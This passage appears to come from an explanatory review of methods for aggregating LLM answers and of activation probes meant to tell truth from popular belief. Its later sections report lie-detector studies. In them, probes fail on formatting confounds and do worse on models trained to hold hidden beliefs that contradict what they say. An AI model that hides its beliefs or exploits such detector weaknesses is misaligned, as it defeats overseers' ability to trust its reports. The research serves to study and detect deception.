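On the 35 expert questions, picking the answer that the surprisingly popular rule rejected was right 80% of the time. On the other benchmarks, this reversed rule did no better than chance. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that the original rule tended to pick wrong answers on the expert questions. But the models' majority votes on those questions were right only 9% to 29% of the time, so picking the opposite of the majority would have been right 71% to 91% of the time, without using the models' predictions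 of the popular answer. The 80% figure is therefore evidence that the questions were hard for these models, but only weak evidence about their predictions.

### Bayesian truth serum

Prelec devised a related method, *Bayesian truth serum*, in 2004 to encourage honest answers when nobody can check them. It also asks people to answer and to predict others' answers. It rewards accurate predictions and gives each answer a score:

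answer score = log(actual share / predicted share)

In the Philadelphia example, using the average predictions, "no" scores ln(0.20 / 0.08) = 0.92 and "yes" scores ln(0.80 / 0.92) = −0.14.

In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu tested several versions of the method on 871 code review items, with four models as judges. Every version, as well as the surprisingly popular rule, was about one point less accurate than a majority vote, a small but statistically significant difference. The pattern was the same on another 150 questions, some of them from TruthfulQA.

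The method did improve *calibration*, meaning how well confidence matches accuracy. Every version reduced calibration error by 21% to 32% compared with a majority vote. Calibration can improve even when accuracy falls. If a panel is 95% confident in all its verdicts but only 80% of them are right, lowering its confidence to 85% improves calibration, even if the change turns a few close verdicts from right to wrong. Liu similarly explains that the method makes extreme scores more moderate, which lowers accuracy somewhat but reduces overconfidence.

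### Gains from reversing the predictions

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) report better results in *Beyond Majority Voting*, but they never asked a model to predict anything. In place of predictions, their method uses how often, across many questions, one model gives a particular answer when another model gives the same or a different one.

They found that the ordinary surprisingly popular rule does *worse* than a majority vote in this setting. One of their examples shows why. Two models are always right on a yes-or-no question, and two others guess. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied at 2–2. The rule works out the expected vote for the right answer by using each model's answer to predict the others':

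- Each good model has a two-thirds chance of voting for it, because the other good model's answer predicts this with certainty and the guessers' answers predict it with a probability of one half.
- Each guesser has a one-half chance, because no other answer says anything about a guess.

The right answer is expected to get 2/3 + 2/3 + 1/2 + 1/2 ≈ 2.33 votes but gets only 2. This makes the wrong answer surprisingly popular, so the rule penalises the good models for agreeing predictably.

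Ai and colleagues' inverse rule calculates what the expected vote would have been if every model had given the other answer. In the example, this is 1.67 votes, and the right answer wins because it gets 2. The reversed rule, which scored 80% on the expert questions, instead takes the option the ordinary rule rejects. If all four models agree, the inverse rule gives their answer, while the reversed rule gives the other one.

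They also estimated each model's accuracy from the agreement between models and weighted its vote accordingly. With two options, the best weight for a model with accuracy *x* is log(*x* / (1 − *x*)). A model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.4. The table gives the percentage accuracy for a group of four fairly strong models, including GPT-4o.

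| Task | Majority vote | Inverse rule | Weighted vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| Which answer is preferred (UltraFeedback) | 72.2 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.1 |
| Who will leave a health programme (ARMMAN) | 85.2 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 85.3 |

Both methods assume that models' errors are independent once the right answer is fixed. If two models make the same mistakes, their agreement can make both look accurate. The methods still beat a majority vote when the group included two models from each family, even though models from the same family probably share many errors. But they couldn't correct most shared mistakes. On the exam questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, the majority vote was right 17.2% of the time, the inverse rule 18.7% and the weighted vote 24.8%. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan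 model the dependence between judges directly, because the pattern of agreement can be more informative than the number of votes.

### Why the results differ

These results conflict less than they appear to. Liu found that the ordinary rule is less accurate than a majority vote among models, as did Ai and colleagues, while Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found no consistent difference. The gains in Ai and colleagues' study came from other methods and were about 0.5 to 1.5 points on the three tasks above. Gains that small would easily go undetected in tests with 100 questions.

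The ordinary rule, which discounts predictable answers, probably helps people more than models because it is more common for most people to be wrong about something a minority knows. Ai and colleagues argue that the models' most common answer is usually right, so applying the rule to them does more harm than good. On hard questions the majority is often wrong, but the other models may be wrong too, which leaves no informed minority for the rule to find.

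An earlier result fits this explanation. *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) adapted the principle to answers from a single model. With GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, this raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by up to 24 points overall and up to 70 points in some categories. TruthfulQA uses questions that people commonly get wrong, and these older models often repeated the popular mistakes, so discounting the obvious answer should help.

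None of these experiments compares how well a model knows the truth with how well it knows human opinion. That would require the direct test described earlier, which asks both what is true and what most people believe about the same claims.

### What a truth probe might detect

Examining a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text, could show whether it represents truth and popularity separately. Researchers do this with probes. To build a truth probe, they label many statements true or false and give the statements to the model. They then find a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and researchers often call this direction a "truth direction".

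Probes are often trained on statements about simple facts, such as which country a city is in. The true statements are also the widely believed ones. Nearly everyone with an opinion on "Paris is in France" believes it, and hardly anyone believes "Paris is in Japan". A direction for common belief would therefore separate true statements from false ones just as well as a direction for truth, and high accuracy on more statements of the same kind can't show which one the probe has found.

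*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) traces this objection to Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), who argued that a probe might pick up any property that correlates with truth in the training data, including how many people believe a claim. Farquhar and colleagues made a related criticism that year of methods that find a direction without using true and false labels.

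One such method looks for a direction in which the probabilities of a statement and its denial add up to 1:

*p*(statement) + *p*(denial) = 1

Truth has this property, and popularity nearly does too. In the amnesia survey, 83% of people agreed with the claim and 14% disagreed, which adds up to 97%. A probe that measured public belief would therefore nearly meet the same requirement while giving the wrong answer about amnesia.

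Schouten and colleagues tested how truth probes respond to context, using versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with 7 or 13 billion parameters. In one test, the model read a description of a picture it couldn't see, such as "Four children are playing in some water", followed by "The children are wet." The first sentence makes the second more likely to be true, so it should raise the probe's score for the second. The probes generally responded to such context, but unrelated sentences often changed their output too. When the researchers shifted the model's activations for the first sentence along the truth direction, the probe's score for the second also tended to change. The direction therefore seems to play a part in how the model draws conclusions.

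This makes a probe's output harder to interpret when a prompt includes opinions. A sentence such as "Most people believe X" might raise the probe's score for X, and a researcher couldn't tell from the score alone whether the model had come to treat X as true or had only registered that people believe it. Schouten and colleagues didn't try to separate a model's beliefs from common ones, and acknowledge that doing so is difficult.

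### Probes and false beliefs

Separating truth from belief requires false claims that somebody believes. Schouten and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Zhu and colleagues used short stories where a character could be wrong about the facts. Simple probes could accurately read both what was true in the story and what the character believed. Models can therefore represent someone else's belief alongside the truth, at least when a story has just described both.

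*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* used false claims that many people once believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light. Its probe for past belief was almost at right angles to its truth probe. The belief probe distinguished these claims from other false claims with 95.2% accuracy, but the truth probe hardly separated them. The truth probe's average score was −1.10 for the once-popular false claims and −0.97 for the other false claims, compared with +0.41 for true claims from the same periods.

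If the truth probe had been tracking what people in those periods believed, the once-popular claims should have scored much higher. But a probe for *present-day* belief would also have given them low scores, because hardly anyone believes in the aether now, so the result leaves Levinstein and Herrmann's objection open.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three models answer questions as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then checked whether probes from earlier research scored the true answers above the false ones.

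At first each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the character. The researchers then put both answers after the character's prompt. They also made three tests in which truth conflicts with something else. In one, a character privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13. In another, only the wrong answer follows a formatting instruction. In the third, examples in the prompt make a false answer more probable than the true one.

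The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B with four of the eight earlier probes and one new probe. Each figure is the chance that the probe scores a random true answer above a random false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0 is always wrong.

| What the probe learned from | Answers with their own prompts | Both with the character's prompt | Private false belief | Formatting instruction |
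|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts stated in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| New probe: plain facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These probes mostly did not mistake a character's private belief for the truth. They did much worse on the formatting test, which suggests that they had partly learned to detect whether an answer follows instructions. The new probe avoided this because its training included cases in which the model was told to answer falsely. Its perfect scores are less impressive than they look, since von Klinski and colleagues designed the training to remove the same confusions they tested for.

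The test that made a false answer more probable is closer to the case of popular belief. The eight earlier probes scored between 0.40 and 1.00 on it. Popular myths appear often in text, so a model may assign them high probability too. A probe that detects probability instead of truth could then classify a myth as true without representing public opinion. But a few examples in a prompt may affect a model differently from a myth repeated throughout its training data, such as one about amnesia spread by films.

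Testing a probe against the characters' beliefs can't settle the matter either. Most people today reject a flat earth, so a probe for common belief would correctly mark the flat-earther's claims as false. The test shows whether a probe follows one character's beliefs, not whether it follows the majority's.

Probe results in general also need cautious interpretation. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. The detectors that used activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had followed instructions to lie, and Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe. Some failures may come from the model being tested rather than the probe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that a simple probe is enough to find a truth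 direction when a model represents truth distinctly, so a more complicated probe may not help when the model doesn't.

### A test with popular myths

No published study seems to have tested a truth probe on myths that a survey shows most people believe today. Such a test would need equal numbers of statements that are popular and true, popular and false, unpopular and true, and unpopular and false, so that popularity gives no clue to truth. The researchers would train one probe to predict truth and another to predict whether most survey respondents agreed, then test both on new topics.

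On the amnesia myth, the truth probe should give a low score and the popularity probe a high one. If a truth probe trained only on simple facts scores the myth high and one trained on the balanced set scores it low, Levinstein and Herrmann were right about the first probe.

Denying a popular myth is an easy way to produce an unpopular truth, but the denial often contains a word such as "not", and a probe might learn to detect that word. Levinstein and Herrmann also found that some earlier probes failed on negated statements. The researchers would therefore need both negated and unnegated statements of every kind.

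Two accurate probes would not prove that the model uses the two kinds of information separately. To test whether it does, researchers could shift the model's activations along each probe's direction while it answers. If it does, moving the amnesia claim towards "unpopular" should change only the answer to "Do most US adults believe this?", and moving it towards "true" should change only the answer to "Is this true?" If either shift changed both answers by about the same amount, the model would probably be using one judgement for both questions.
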